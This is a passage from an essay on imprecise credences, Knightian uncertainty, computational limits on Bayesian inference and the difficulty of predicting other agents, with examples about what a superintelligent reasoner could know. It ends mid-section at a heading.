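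The agent could avoid this by betting as if p were the midpoint of its range, 0.45. But a ticket that pays $100 if it rains would then be worth exactly $45 to the agent, and Elga finds this just as suspicious as a credence of exactly 0.45. Alternatively, the agent could narrow its range to between 0.6 and 0.8 after refusing Bet A, which would lead it to accept Bet B. By the same rule, someone who put on a raincoat would become more confident of rain, although the choice of coat is no evidence about the weather.

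The agent could also plan to accept Bet B whenever it has refused Bet A. This resembles Thornley's policy of never choosing anything worse than an option already turned down. Elga objects that Bet B's possible winnings and losses are the same whether or not the agent refused Bet A, so an agent that cares only about money should ignore the refusal. This is a reasonable objection to the plan as a principle of rationality, but a designer could still build a machine that follows the plan and collects the $5.

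Other philosophers reject the demand. Isaac Levi accepted that refusing both bets can be rational. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga assumes too much about how choices at different times must fit together. Moss (2014), in *Credal Dilemmas*, takes our conflicting intuitions about such sequences of choices as evidence for imprecise credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who cannot rank two goods, such as two careers, faces similar trouble over a series of choices. If Elga's argument worked, it would also prove that no two goods are incomparable, which seems too strong.

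Elga (2012) concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that the argument fails against one rule for imprecise credences. Under maximin expected utility, the agent chooses the act whose expected utility is highest under the least favourable probability in its set. If the agent has already accepted Bet A, it will also accept Bet B, because doing so replaces a possible expected loss of $5 with a certain gain of $5. If it has refused A, it will refuse B and gain nothing. An agent that foresees this will accept both. The rule has other drawbacks, but the two bets alone do not show that a rational agent must have exact credences.

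Even if Elga's argument showed that a rational agent needs exact credences, it would not determine which ones. Elga allows that two perfectly rational agents with the same evidence might have different credences. This limits the argument's force against DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* (2026), which restated the case for suspending judgement. Grilo (2026), in a post also titled *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, cited Elga's paper as grounds for setting DiGiovanni's argument aside. But if one altruist's exact credences favour a strategy and another's favour its opposite, Elga's argument does not show which altruist is right.

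### A coin toss that makes a belief vaguer

The philosopher Roger White devised a puzzle about how imprecise beliefs change. In it, you know nothing about a statement X, such as a claim from an unfamiliar science, but White knows whether it is true. He writes "X" on one side of a fair coin and "not X" on the other, putting the true one on the heads side. He then covers the coin's markings so you can't tell which side is heads. He tosses the coin, and it lands with "X" facing up.

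Before the toss, your credence in heads was exactly 0.5. You now know that the coin landed heads if and only if X is true, so your credences in heads and in X must be equal. If your credence in X ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, and the toss seems to give you no evidence about X, your credence in heads must now have the same range. The same would have happened if "not X" had landed face up, so you could have predicted before the toss that your exact credence in heads would become vague. Philosophers call this effect dilation.

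White considers it a sign that something is wrong with imprecise credences. Under Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, your present credence should match the credence you expect to have later. Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that combining Joyce's account with this principle can lead to inconsistent beliefs. If so, defenders of imprecise credences must either justify rejecting the principle or accept that the rational credences in this case are exact.

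Joyce's defence begins by treating the set of probabilities as a committee. One member has a credence of 0.9 in X. Its credence in heads rises to 0.9 if "X" lands face up and falls to 0.1 if "not X" does. The average is 0.5, so this member obeys the principle. For a member with a credence of 0.1 in X, the changes are reversed. The two members agree about heads before the toss and disagree afterwards because they already disagreed about X. The range of credences in heads is the same after either result, but each member's credence depends on which side lands face up.

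This makes the result less paradoxical than it looks. An agent with an exact credence of 0.9 in X would also find the toss informative about heads, so the puzzle does not show that exact credences are better in general. Dilation can still be costly. Suppose you can bet on the same coin, winning $3 on heads and losing $2 on tails. Before looking, you expect to gain $0.50. After looking, your expected gain ranges from −$1.50 to $2.50, so if you are cautious you may refuse the bet. You might therefore pay not to look, which an agent maximizing expected utility with an exact credence would never do here.

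Imprecise credences are also hard to score for accuracy. One common rule for exact credences gives a forecaster who reports q a penalty of (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not. A forecaster whose credence is 0.3 expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 0.3 and 0.25 for reporting 0.5, and minimizes the expected penalty by reporting 0.3. In *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016) use a theorem that no rule of this kind has the corresponding property for imprecise probabilities to argue that Joyce cannot hold both that accuracy makes credences rational and that credences may be imprecise. This is a real difficulty for Joyce, but a rule that rewards honest reporting does not provide a way for the forecaster to arrive at the credence of 0.3.

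### Absorbing Knightian uncertainty into ordinary credences

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that Knightian uncertainty is a label for several limits of an agent with finite resources, not a special kind of uncertainty. For example, such an agent fails to think of some hypotheses, but it can consider whether surprises are more likely to raise or lower its credence and adjust in advance. If it can't tell, it can keep its current credence and expect it to change.

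Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.5 that a cure for Alzheimer's disease will exist in 70 years. It might expect its credence in 35 years to be either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal probability. The average is still 0.5, so its beliefs are consistent, but it has good reason to gather information and keep its options open. Advocates of Knightian uncertainty usually recommend the same behaviour.

Soares also considers agents that cannot find an exact credence by introspection. For example, nobody can name the minute that a fossil dinosaur is as likely to have been born before as after. But if the world's survival depended on it, people would have to choose as well as they could. He recommends that such an agent average the credences it considers plausible.

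Averaging works well for an agent whose vagueness comes from a limited mind, but it requires weights. If the agent's evidence does not favour a probability of 0.1 or 0.8 for toothpaste, it may not favour any particular weights either. Equal weights give 0.45, while giving 0.1 three times as much weight gives 0.275. The agent could average over different weights, but would then have to weight those. Advocates of imprecision face a similar regress, since they may be unsure which set of probabilities fits the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives only a practical reason for stopping at sets, which is that anything more complicated is harder to use.

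Soares's cases do not include Joyce's coin. An agent could consider every possible bias and have perfect access to its own beliefs, yet still lack evidence about which bias the coin has. Forcing the agent to bet does not give it that evidence, even if an observer could describe its choice with a number.

### How easily a credence would shift

A middle position is that an agent should always have an exact credence, but that a credence based on little evidence is easy to change. The philosopher Brian Skyrms called resistance to change resilience. Consider an agent that starts by treating every bias of a coin as equally likely. Before any tosses, its credence in heads is 1/2, and one head raises it to 2/3. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, its credence is again 1/2, but another head raises it only to 52/103, or about 0.505. The first increase is about 34 times as large as the second.

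Resilience helps the agent decide whether to investigate. If it can watch one toss before betting on the next, its chance of winning rises from 1/2 to 2/3 with the new coin but hardly changes with the tested one. If it has to bet immediately, the coins are equally good. Someone who thinks it is rational to prefer the tested coin will find this unsatisfactory. The agent could value resilience for its own sake, but then it would no longer be maximizing expected utility in the ordinary sense.

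Joyce's complaint also applies to resilience. An agent that thinks the new coin has either two heads or two tails raises its probability of heads from 1/2 to 1 after seeing one head, while an agent that is certain the coin is fair stays at 1/2. Before any tosses, the agent has no more evidence for a particular degree of resilience than for a particular bias. Resilience describes the effect of limited evidence well once the agent has a prior, but it does not justify that prior.

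The width of a range of probabilities doesn't reliably measure the amount of evidence. Two equally trustworthy witnesses may give detailed but conflicting testimony about a coin, which leaves a wide range despite a lot of evidence. In White's puzzle, the credence in heads starts out exact because the coin is fair, even though no one has watched it land many times.

### A perfect reasoner with little evidence

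Suppose an agent that reasons perfectly advises the farmer in the valley without weather records. Its general knowledge rules out very extreme priors. The lowest remaining prior is equivalent to having seen 1 storm in 10 weeks, and the highest to having seen 9. The agent then observes three dry weeks. The probability of a storm next week is now 1/13 (about 0.08) under the lowest prior and 9/13 (about 0.69) under the highest. Waiting is worth 93 under the lowest prior and 38 under the highest, while harvesting today is worth 60.

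On Joyce's view, the agent should keep the whole range, so it faces ambiguity. It reasons perfectly but has too little data. A hundred weeks of records would bring the two priors close to agreement, but the farmer cannot wait that long.

On Elga's view, the agent must have an exact credence, but it could be 0.08 or 0.69, so two perfect reasoners could give the farmer opposite advice. Each would face risk on the subjective interpretation of probability, but neither would know a probability that the evidence had singled out. An agent that followed Soares and gave the two priors equal weight would settle on 5/13, or about 0.38, and advise waiting. Carr would allow this credence but leave open whether it is the one the agent ought to have. If the agent also tracked resilience, it would know how much another week of records might change its advice, and would look for records from nearby valleys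 before the farmer had to decide.

Only Schoenfield's view implies that perfect reasoning would be enough for an agent to face only risk. If evidence like the three dry weeks, together with the agent's general knowledge, always supports exactly one credence, a perfect reasoner will find that credence and face risk in the stronger sense that the evidence warrants its probabilities. But nobody has shown how to derive that credence from such evidence, and the bag with the jellyfish is a reason to doubt that it always exists.

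## Limits of computation and of the agent's model of the world

Unlike the perfect reasoner advising the farmer, a superintelligence with finite resources does not immediately know everything that follows from its prior and its evidence. These may determine the exact probability of a storm, but calculating it may take longer than the farmer can wait. The agent's memory is also a tiny part of the world it must model, so the truth may not be among the hypotheses it can consider.

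### Too many states to add up

An agent can find the probability of an event by adding up the probabilities of all the states in which it occurs. Three hundred yes-or-no variables have more joint states than the observable universe has atoms, and a computer that checked 10¹⁸ states per second would need more than 10⁶⁴ years to check them all. A computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more variables in the same time, because each added variable doubles the number of states.

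Agents can often avoid this sum. Suppose a storm follows 60% of stormy weeks and 20% of dry ones, and earlier weeks make no difference. After a stormy week, the probability of a storm is 0.6 for the next week, 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44 for the week after, and 0.376 for the third. Repeating this calculation gives a forecast for the 300th week in 300 short steps, even though the weather could follow any of 2³⁰⁰ sequences over that time.

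This chain is a simple Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which variables depend directly on which others and with what probabilities. Calculation becomes harder when each variable depends on several others that are themselves connected, as in an economy.

Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, imagines a policymaker who wants to know how hardware and regulation affect the speed of AI development. Each of the three variables has ten levels, so there are only 1,000 joint states. But the policymaker does not know how the variables are related, and there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible rules that assign a speed to every combination of hardware and regulation. Pilditch adds further terms to reach 10¹²⁰ possible worlds, which would take about 3 × 10⁹⁴ years to check at 10¹⁸ per second. This figure exaggerates the difficulty of the problem. If each combination gives no evidence about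 the others, the policymaker can keep a probability for each of the ten speeds under each of the 100 combinations and update each combination separately, which takes only 1,000 numbers.

### Exact and approximate inference

Not every network has such a shortcut. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that calculating exact probabilities in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a proposed solution can be checked quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a 2026 post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking at 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every possible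 group. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast method for any NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

Cooper's result holds because a probability can encode the answer to a puzzle. Suppose three coin tosses decide whether A, B and C are true, and the puzzle is to satisfy both "A or B" and "C or not A". Four of the eight possible outcomes satisfy both, so the probability is 1/2. An agent that could calculate every such probability exactly could count the solutions to any puzzle of this kind. A probability above zero would also prove that a solution exists, and deciding whether a large puzzle has a solution is among the hardest problems in NP.

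Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating probabilities is NP-hard too. An agent can guarantee an error of at most 0.5 by always answering 0.5, but once it has to take evidence into account, guaranteeing a maximum error of even 0.49 is NP-hard.

To see why, suppose an agent had a fast method with that guarantee. It could estimate the probability of A given that all the puzzle's requirements hold. The estimate would be at most 0.49 if A is false in every solution, and at least 0.51 if A is true in every solution. The agent could set A to true if the estimate is above 0.5 and to false otherwise, and at least one solution would always remain. By doing the same for each remaining variable in turn, it would solve the puzzle.

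The agent can easily approximate an event's probability when it has no evidence to account for. It can simulate the network 10,000 times and count how often the event occurs, which usually gives the probability to within about 0.01. If it has evidence, it can count only the runs that match. When the evidence consists of 30 independent observations that each had an even chance, about one run in a billion will match. Better sampling methods often help, but Princeton LIPS's *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* notes that, under reasonable assumptions, a computer can efficiently sample some distributions whose probabilities it cannot efficiently compute. An agent facing such a distribution could quickly generate typical futures without being able to work out how probable a particular one is.

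### What worst-case hardness implies

NP-hard problems have no fast general method unless P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most experts doubt that P equals NP, but nobody has disproved it. Computational Complexity warns readers not to expect AI to settle the question soon.

AI has settled some related questions. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes proofs by Anthropic and OpenAI of an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P and NP differ. The proofs concern the permanent, which can count, for example, the ways to match workers to jobs they are qualified for. They show that the size of any formula-like circuit of additions and multiplications that computes the permanent must grow faster than every fixed power of the number of workers. This strengthens the case that exact counting, and with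 it exact inference, is hard. However, a sampling method known for years approximates such counts quickly, so a problem that is hard to solve exactly can still be easy to solve well enough.

Other bounds have turned out to be too pessimistic. In 1999, computer scientists proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that the time to solve the hardest puzzles like the one above, with at most three variables in each requirement, grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI and Anthropic disproved it in October 2026. OpenAI's method also counts the solutions exactly, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, so it bears directly on exact inference. Its running time grows roughly like exp(n/√log n) for n variables, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *Podcast about the Topic*. Taken at face value, this formula still gives more than 10⁵⁴ steps for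 300 variables. Anthropic's paper states that its result implies nothing about solving such puzzles in practice, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi*.

NP-hardness is also a claim about the worst case. If P and NP differ, no method is fast on every instance of an NP-hard problem, but a particular instance may be manageable, even a huge one. Finding the shortest tour through a set of places is NP-hard, and Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes an instance with 24,978 places in Sweden. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a tour 855,597 units long. By June researchers had proved that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units, so his was at most 69 units too long, or less than 0.01%. Proving that it was the shortest took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years on one processor.

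Hard instances are not necessarily rare, though. Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, report that the hardest instances of several problems lie in a narrow range of conditions, but that many real-world instances researchers have examined are highly complex. People also create hard instances on purpose, as cryptographers do. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) argues that AI and other advances already provide most of the benefits expected if P equalled NP, without breaking our codes. A superintelligence might therefore cope well with most natural problems, but less well with those that another capable agent designs to be hard.

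Pilditch hopes that quantum computers might help with the remaining cases. Aaronson warns in his blog's banner that quantum computers won't solve hard problems instantly by trying all the solutions in parallel. For a search with no structure to exploit, the best possible quantum method reduces the number of steps to about its square root. For 2³⁰⁰ possibilities, that leaves about 10⁴⁵ steps.

### Why Savage's theory fits hard problems badly

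Bossaerts and colleagues use two sets of bets to illustrate the problem. Bayes' rule works very well in the first set, where each of ten securities will pay either $1 or nothing and comes with 30 signals that are right 70% of the time. If 21 of a security's signals are favourable and 9 are not, the odds that it will pay are (7/3)¹², or about 26,000 to 1.

The second set concerns a backpack that can carry a weight of 265. There are ten items with known weights and values, and a security for each item pays $1 if that item belongs to the most valuable combination that fits. The agent has all the relevant information and nothing is random, but it still has to find the best combination. This is the second, fifth and eighth items, which together weigh exactly 265 and are worth 375. There are only 82 ways to fill the backpack until nothing else fits. An agent that tried these at random would have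 a 31% chance of finding the best one in 30 attempts and would need about 245 attempts to raise the chance to 95%, so it would be quicker to list all 82.

Savage requires an agent to have a complete ranking of its possible acts. If the acts are sets of items to pack, an agent with this ranking already knows which set is best, but with hundreds of items it may be unable to work that out. Defenders of Savage often answer that an agent only has to act *as if* it had done the calculation. Bossaerts and colleagues reply that an agent whose choices always match the solutions to an intractable problem must have solved it somehow.

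The agent could instead treat the solution as unknown, give each security a probability of 0.5, and revise these probabilities as it tries different sets. Bossaerts and colleagues accept that this can be consistent, but object that consistency does not make learning fast. That is true, but Savage's theory does not require the agent to search at random. It could simply pack items in order of value per unit of weight, highest first. This selects the first five, worth 322, and leaves 42 units of capacity that no remaining item fits. If the agent could cut up the sixth item, which is worth 1.4 per unit of weight, it could fill the gap and reach 322 + 42 × 1.4 = 380.8. No set of whole items can be worth more than that. So once the agent has found the set worth 375, it knows without checking the others that this set is at most 5 short of the best.

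People find such problems difficult too. In one experiment, about 77% of participants found the best set in the easiest problems and about 7% in the hardest, although they put more effort into the harder ones. Bossaerts (2026), in *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty*, writes that decision theorists have traditionally classed this kind of uncertainty as ambiguity, but that people don't respond to it as theories of ambiguity predict. Another difference from ambiguity is that enough thought will solve the backpack problem but won't reveal how many white balls are in Ellsberg's urn.

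### Probabilities for facts of logic

The backpack is an example of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what an agent already knows but that it has not computed. Another example is the digit of pi in decimal place 10¹⁰⁰. An agent that has not calculated the digit can sensibly give each possibility from 0 to 9 a probability of 0.1. But the ordinary rules of probability require a probability of 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others, because the definition of pi determines the answer. Anyone who had computed the digit could buy a bet on it from the agent for $0.10 that was certain to pay $1.

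A probability of 0.1 for each digit is well supported, because each digit occurs about equally often among the trillions that people have computed. Many logical questions have no such statistics. Before October 2026, most experts believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and hundreds of papers relied on it. An agent could have checked how often other widely believed conjectures turned out to be true, but it would have had to decide which ones were similar enough. Its situation would have resembled Knightian uncertainty, although the answer was already fixed and a good enough mathematician could have found it by thinking.

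Even an unlimited search for proofs cannot settle some questions. The Busy Beaver number BB(n) is the longest running time of any program of size n that eventually stops, when the programs are written for a simple kind of computer. Each BB(n) is a definite whole number, but Aaronson reports a proof that the standard axioms of set theory do not determine the value of BB(230). An agent could adopt stronger axioms, but it would then have to decide how confident to be in them.

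### Logical induction

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Like a market, the method sets a daily price for a ticket on each of many mathematical statements. A ticket pays $1 if its statement is true, and its price serves as the statement's probability. A separate program keeps producing proofs, so the value of some tickets becomes known over time. The traders are fast programs that look for patterns in the prices. A method counts as a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

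Suppose a market keeps pricing tickets at $0.20 that pay $1 if a digit of pi is 7, for digits too distant to compute yet. If only a tenth of these digits turn out to be 7, a trader can keep selling tickets for an average gain of $0.10 each. To prevent unlimited profits, the market must eventually lower the price. If no fast trader can find a better pattern in the digits, the price approaches $0.10. Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that achieves this for all fast traders at once. It includes more traders each day, limits their budgets, and sets prices at which their combined trades make almost no profit however the open questions turn out.

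The price of each statement approaches a limit, and these limits obey the laws of probability. A logical inductor can also price provable statements near $1 long before it finds their proofs. If a fast program lists an endless series of provable statements, the price of the nth statement on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long the proofs are.

None of this helps much when an agent has to make one decision today. If we replaced any logical inductor's prices for the first million days with nonsense, it would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a limited profit in a million days. The definition therefore doesn't constrain what the agent believes on any particular day, whereas Solomonoff's theorem at least limits the total error. The logical induction algorithm is also far too slow to use. Choosing between acts raises a further problem. Bets about what would happen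 if the agent took some act are called off when it takes another, so if it never takes that act, no trader can profit by correcting a wrong price.

Logical induction shows that credences in unproved statements need not be arbitrary in the long run. A superintelligence would probably have faster methods that worked well in practice, and it could test them on questions it later answered. The results of these tests would be most useful for routine questions, such as those about digits, and least useful for a question unlike any it had answered before.

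### When every hypothesis is wrong

Realizability is the condition that the agent gives the true environment a nonzero probability. When this condition fails, an agent can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still become confident of something false.

Suppose storms come at random in half of all weeks, but the farmer considers only two hypotheses, that they come in 40% of weeks or in 60%. He starts by treating these as equally likely. Each stormy week multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each dry week divides them by 1.5. The odds are then 1.5ⁿ, where n is the number of stormy weeks minus the number of dry weeks. In a typical record of 100 weeks, n is about 10 or −10.

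| Weeks so far | Storms so far | Odds | Farmer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55 | 58 to 1 for 60% | Harvest today |
| 400 | 190 | 3,300 to 1 for 40% | Wait |
| 10,000 | 5,050 | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 for 60% | Harvest today |

The farmer becomes almost certain of one false hypothesis, then of the other, and then the first again. At the true rate of 50%, harvesting today is always better.

The error can also be permanent. Suppose the farmer considers only two hypotheses, that the weekly chance of a storm is 40% or that it is 70%, and 40% is closer to the truth. After 50 storms in 100 weeks, the odds in favour of 40% are about 800 to 1, and in the long run more data of the same kind increases them without limit. A farmer who believes the 40% hypothesis thinks waiting is worth 64 and so waits every time.

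The farmer could notice the mistake by comparing the favoured hypothesis with the record. A rate of 60% would produce about 6,000 storms in 10,000 weeks, far more than the 5,050 recorded. Bayes' rule does not include this check, because it only compares the hypotheses with one another, but statisticians often make it and a superintelligence surely would. It could then add better hypotheses, but only if the record was long enough to expose the error, and the enlarged list may still leave out the true hypothesis.

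A wrong list of hypotheses sometimes does little harm. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes an agent that assumes a coin has a fixed bias and uses Laplace's rule of succession. If the coin simply alternates, as in Putnam's example, the agent's probability of heads approaches 1/2, which matches the average. But if the coin lands heads once, then tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times and so on, the agent never finds a good approximation. After the four heads, it has seen five heads in seven tosses and gives the next head a probability of 6/9, but the next eight tosses are all tails. At the end of every long run, it gives a probability of about 2/3 that the next toss will continue the run.

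### A model smaller than the world

A designer could try to guarantee realizability by including every possible hypothesis. Solomonoff's prior includes every computable hypothesis, but no computer can calculate that prior. A physical agent is also limited by its memory. If it can store only a trillion bits, it cannot record the exact state of a world that takes a trillion trillion bits to describe.

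The agent is also part of the world it models, so an exact model would have to include all of the agent's own calculations. A program can contain a complete copy of its own code, but it generally cannot run that copy fast enough to predict what it will do next. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* calls this problem irreflexivity and notes that it also arises when an agent plans to modify itself or shares its environment with equally capable agents. The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, quoted there, says that "Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". Her response, infra-Bayesianism, lets a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions, so that it can describe part of the world and leave the rest unspecified.

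A reader of the essay objected that an agent can learn which hypothesis is true without being able to calculate its predictions in general. Suppose a hidden process takes a network of people and reports either the size of the largest group who are all friends or the size of the largest group in which no two people are friends. Both sizes are intractable to compute for large networks. But the agent can submit a network of 100 people who are all friends. The process would report 100 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the agent can identify it with a single query.

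The reply was that such cases are rare outside contrived examples. To escape the problem, designers would need a set of hypotheses that they could specify in practice, that an agent could feasibly learn from, and that contained an exact description of the universe. This seems extremely unlikely, so any physical agent's list of hypotheses will almost certainly omit the truth. But an agent seldom needs an exact description. Engineers build bridges using Newton's laws, which are false. The farmer's false hypothesis led to the wrong choice only because it put the probability of a storm at 0.4, below the 4/9 threshold at which harvesting becomes better than waiting.

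### What more computing power buys

Pilditch distinguishes optimal reasoning under uncertainty from reasoning that is merely better than a human's. There are two obstacles to optimal reasoning. One is the explosion in the number of possibilities, which more computing power can reduce. The other is what Pilditch calls deep uncertainty, such as relevant variables that nobody knows about. Pilditch argues that deep uncertainty limits the accuracy of even a superintelligence, defined as an agent with infinite computing power. An agent with finite resources faces both obstacles.

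An agent also cannot simply adjust for what its model leaves out. Even if it knew that the model omitted half of the relevant variables, halving its confidence would not be a reliable correction, because the missing half might matter much more than the other half, or hardly at all.

Reasoning better than people is a much easier target, because people face the same limits and usually reason much less well than those limits allow. In 2024, Pilditch saw no evidence that AI had reached this target, but thought it could. The tests cited, including one from 2023 in which GPT-4 made worse forecasts than people, provide little evidence about the AI systems of late 2026.

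How much an agent gains from more computing power therefore depends on what limits its performance. Suppose a human dispatcher plans a delivery route 10% longer than the shortest one, and a machine plans one 0.1% longer. Even a thousand times more computing power would shorten the machine's route by at most another 0.1%. A road closure that neither knows about could add 20% to both routes, and only new information would help them avoid it.

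The agent must also decide when to stop calculating. Bossaerts and colleagues note that many models in which an agent allocates its thinking optimally are as intractable as the problems it is thinking about. A cruder rule may be enough. In the backpack example, an agent that has found the set worth 375 knows that searching further can add at most 5. If the search would use resources worth more than that, the agent should stop, and it can decide this without estimating the probability that a better set exists.

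## Predicting other capable agents and oneself

Another agent may change its plans once it works out what others expect, whereas forecasting a storm does not change its course. Greater intelligence helps an agent predict weaker opponents, but it helps much less against an equal, who can use the same intelligence to avoid being predictable.

An agent may be unable to predict an opponent even if it knows the opponent's complete design. Suppose two programs have copies of each other's code, and each tries to run the other and then choose the best reply. The first program simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on, so neither ever finishes. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a scene in *The Princess Bride* in which a man tries to work out which of two cups his opponent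 has poisoned by speculating about what the opponent thinks he will think.

### Matching pennies

Matching pennies is the simplest game with this difficulty. Two players each show a coin, heads or tails, at the same time. The matcher wins a dollar if the coins match, and the mismatcher wins a dollar if they differ. A matcher who expects heads shows heads. A mismatcher who foresees this shows tails, a matcher who foresees that also shows tails, and so on without end.

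If the matcher uses a deterministic method to forecast the next move from past rounds, a mismatcher who can reproduce the method will win every round. Forecasting with probabilities does not help, because for any such rule, some strategy defeats it, as Nachbar (1996) points out in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*. This is Putnam's diagonal argument, with an opponent who has a reason to choose whichever move the rule gives the lower probability.

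The matcher can protect itself by tossing a fair coin. If the mismatcher shows heads with probability q, the matcher expects to gain 2q − 1 dollars by showing heads and 1 − 2q by showing tails, so tossing a fair coin gives an average of zero whatever q is. If both players toss fair coins, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. This pair of strategies is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and it is the only one in the game. Players who know that they are both following it face risk, because each knows that the other will show heads with probability 1/2.

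The equilibrium does not supply those odds to a player who is unsure what the other will do. Against a fair coin, every strategy earns the mismatcher the same average, so the mismatcher has no reason to toss a coin too. The matcher can toss a coin and break even whatever q is, or estimate q and try to win. If it estimates q at 0.6, it expects to gain $0.20 on average by showing heads, but a mismatcher who foresees this will show tails and win a dollar. The matcher can always form a credence about q, but the more predictably it acts on that credence, the more reason the opponent has to make it wrong.

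### Perfectly rational players who never learn to predict

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, proved that in some games players cannot learn the odds of each other's moves from repeated play, even if they reason perfectly.

In their example the players win prizes instead of dollars. The mismatcher buys the matcher an ice cream cone if both show heads and a milkshake if both show tails. The matcher buys the mismatcher a coke if only the matcher shows heads and a bag of chips if only the mismatcher does. Neither player knows how much the other likes these prizes.

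Suppose for now that the players care only about the current round and that both predict well. If the matcher is certain to show tails, the mismatcher will foresee it and show heads, and the matcher should have foreseen that. So at least one player must be randomizing. But a strictly rational player randomizes only when both options have exactly the same expected utility. For the mismatcher to randomize when it thinks the matcher will show heads with probability 0.127, winning a coke and not having to buy a cone must together be worth exactly 873/127, or about 6.87, times as much to it as winning chips and not having to buy a milkshake.

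If the players' tastes are drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability of hitting that ratio exactly is zero. Other records of play lead to different forecasts and ratios, but we can number all the possible records 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the probability of hitting any of their ratios is still zero. In almost every round, therefore, at least one player gives a substantial probability to one action when the opponent is certain to take the other.

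The full theorem also covers players who care about the future. It starts from a two-player game with finitely many actions, where the players' interests are directly opposed and every equilibrium uses every action. The payoffs are then changed once, by small random amounts drawn from a continuous distribution that both players know. Each player sees only its own payoffs, maximizes its expected utility perfectly, gives later rounds less weight, and learns about the other only from observed actions. The players can have any priors and learning methods consistent with what they know. If the random amounts are small enough, it is practically certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other and that play never settles near an equilibrium. In *The possible and the impossible in multi-agent learning*, Young calls this "an uncertainty principle for strategic interactions".

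More intelligence would not help, since the players already reason perfectly, but relaxing other assumptions might. Suppose the random part of each payoff is at most half a cent in either direction. A player who tosses a fair coin against an opponent doing the same then loses at most half a cent per round compared with the best choice. Two players who tolerate that loss can keep tossing coins and predict each other's odds correctly. A superintelligence might also learn its opponent's payoffs from something other than the opponent's actions, such as the opponent's code, though an equally capable opponent would try to hide them.

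Foster and Young's players have a probability forecast for every round, but at least one player's forecasts do not approach what the opponent actually intends. An outside observer may still see stable frequencies. In fictitious play, each player assumes that the probability of each of the opponent's moves equals its past frequency. In matching pennies, both players then show heads about half the time in the long run. A forecast of 1/2 is right on average, even though the opponent's method allows only one move in a typical round.

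### Strategies missing from the list

Nachbar found a different obstacle, which arises even when the players know each other's payoffs. Suppose each player in matching pennies thinks the other must be following one of three strategies: always showing heads, always showing tails, or tossing a fair coin every time. A player could easily learn to predict any of these. But a player who learns should also use what it learns, and none of the three strategies responds to the other player's moves. One of the matcher's best plans is to guess in the first round and then copy the mismatcher's first move forever. The mismatcher can likewise guess once and then always show the opposite of the matcher's first move. If they follow these plans, each is using a strategy to which the other gave probability zero.

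If both guess heads, the matcher shows heads in every later round and the mismatcher shows tails, so the matcher loses them all. Because the matcher has seen a head followed by a tail, it is certain that the mismatcher is tossing a coin, and it expects to win half the rounds. A hundred more tails would not change that belief or expectation, although a fair coin would produce them with probability only 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

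A superintelligence would soon add "heads once, then tails" to its list of strategies, but Nachbar's theorem shows why longer lists do not solve the problem in general. A best reply to beliefs about a longer list tends to be more complicated than any strategy on it. A list of every possible strategy would contain the best replies, but then no prior would let a player learn to predict every strategy on the list.

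The theorem applies to games in which neither player has a weakly dominant strategy, one that is never worse than the alternatives and sometimes better. The players must be sufficiently impatient, though in matching pennies and many other games the result holds for any degree of patience. The lists must also be "neutral". For example, they cannot depend on the payoffs, they must treat the players alike, and if they contain a strategy they must also contain trivial variants of it, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped. Nachbar proves that under these conditions no beliefs allow both players to learn to predict every strategy on the other's list and also to find a best reply on their own list. He claims only that caution and rationality cannot guarantee successful learning, not that learning must fail in practice.

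*Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) extends the result to players who randomize and who maximize only approximately, so tolerating small losses is not a general solution. The proof gives each strategy an "evil twin", an opposing strategy that a player could not learn to predict without also learning that its own strategy was a mistake. If a player can learn to predict every strategy on its list, and the list includes the evil twin of its own strategy, then its own strategy cannot be a best reply to its beliefs.

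The matcher in the three-strategy example assigns an exact probability to every move, but none of its hypotheses is true. This failure of realizability is particularly hard to avoid when predicting other agents, because each agent's best strategy depends on what the others believe.

### Agents that include one another

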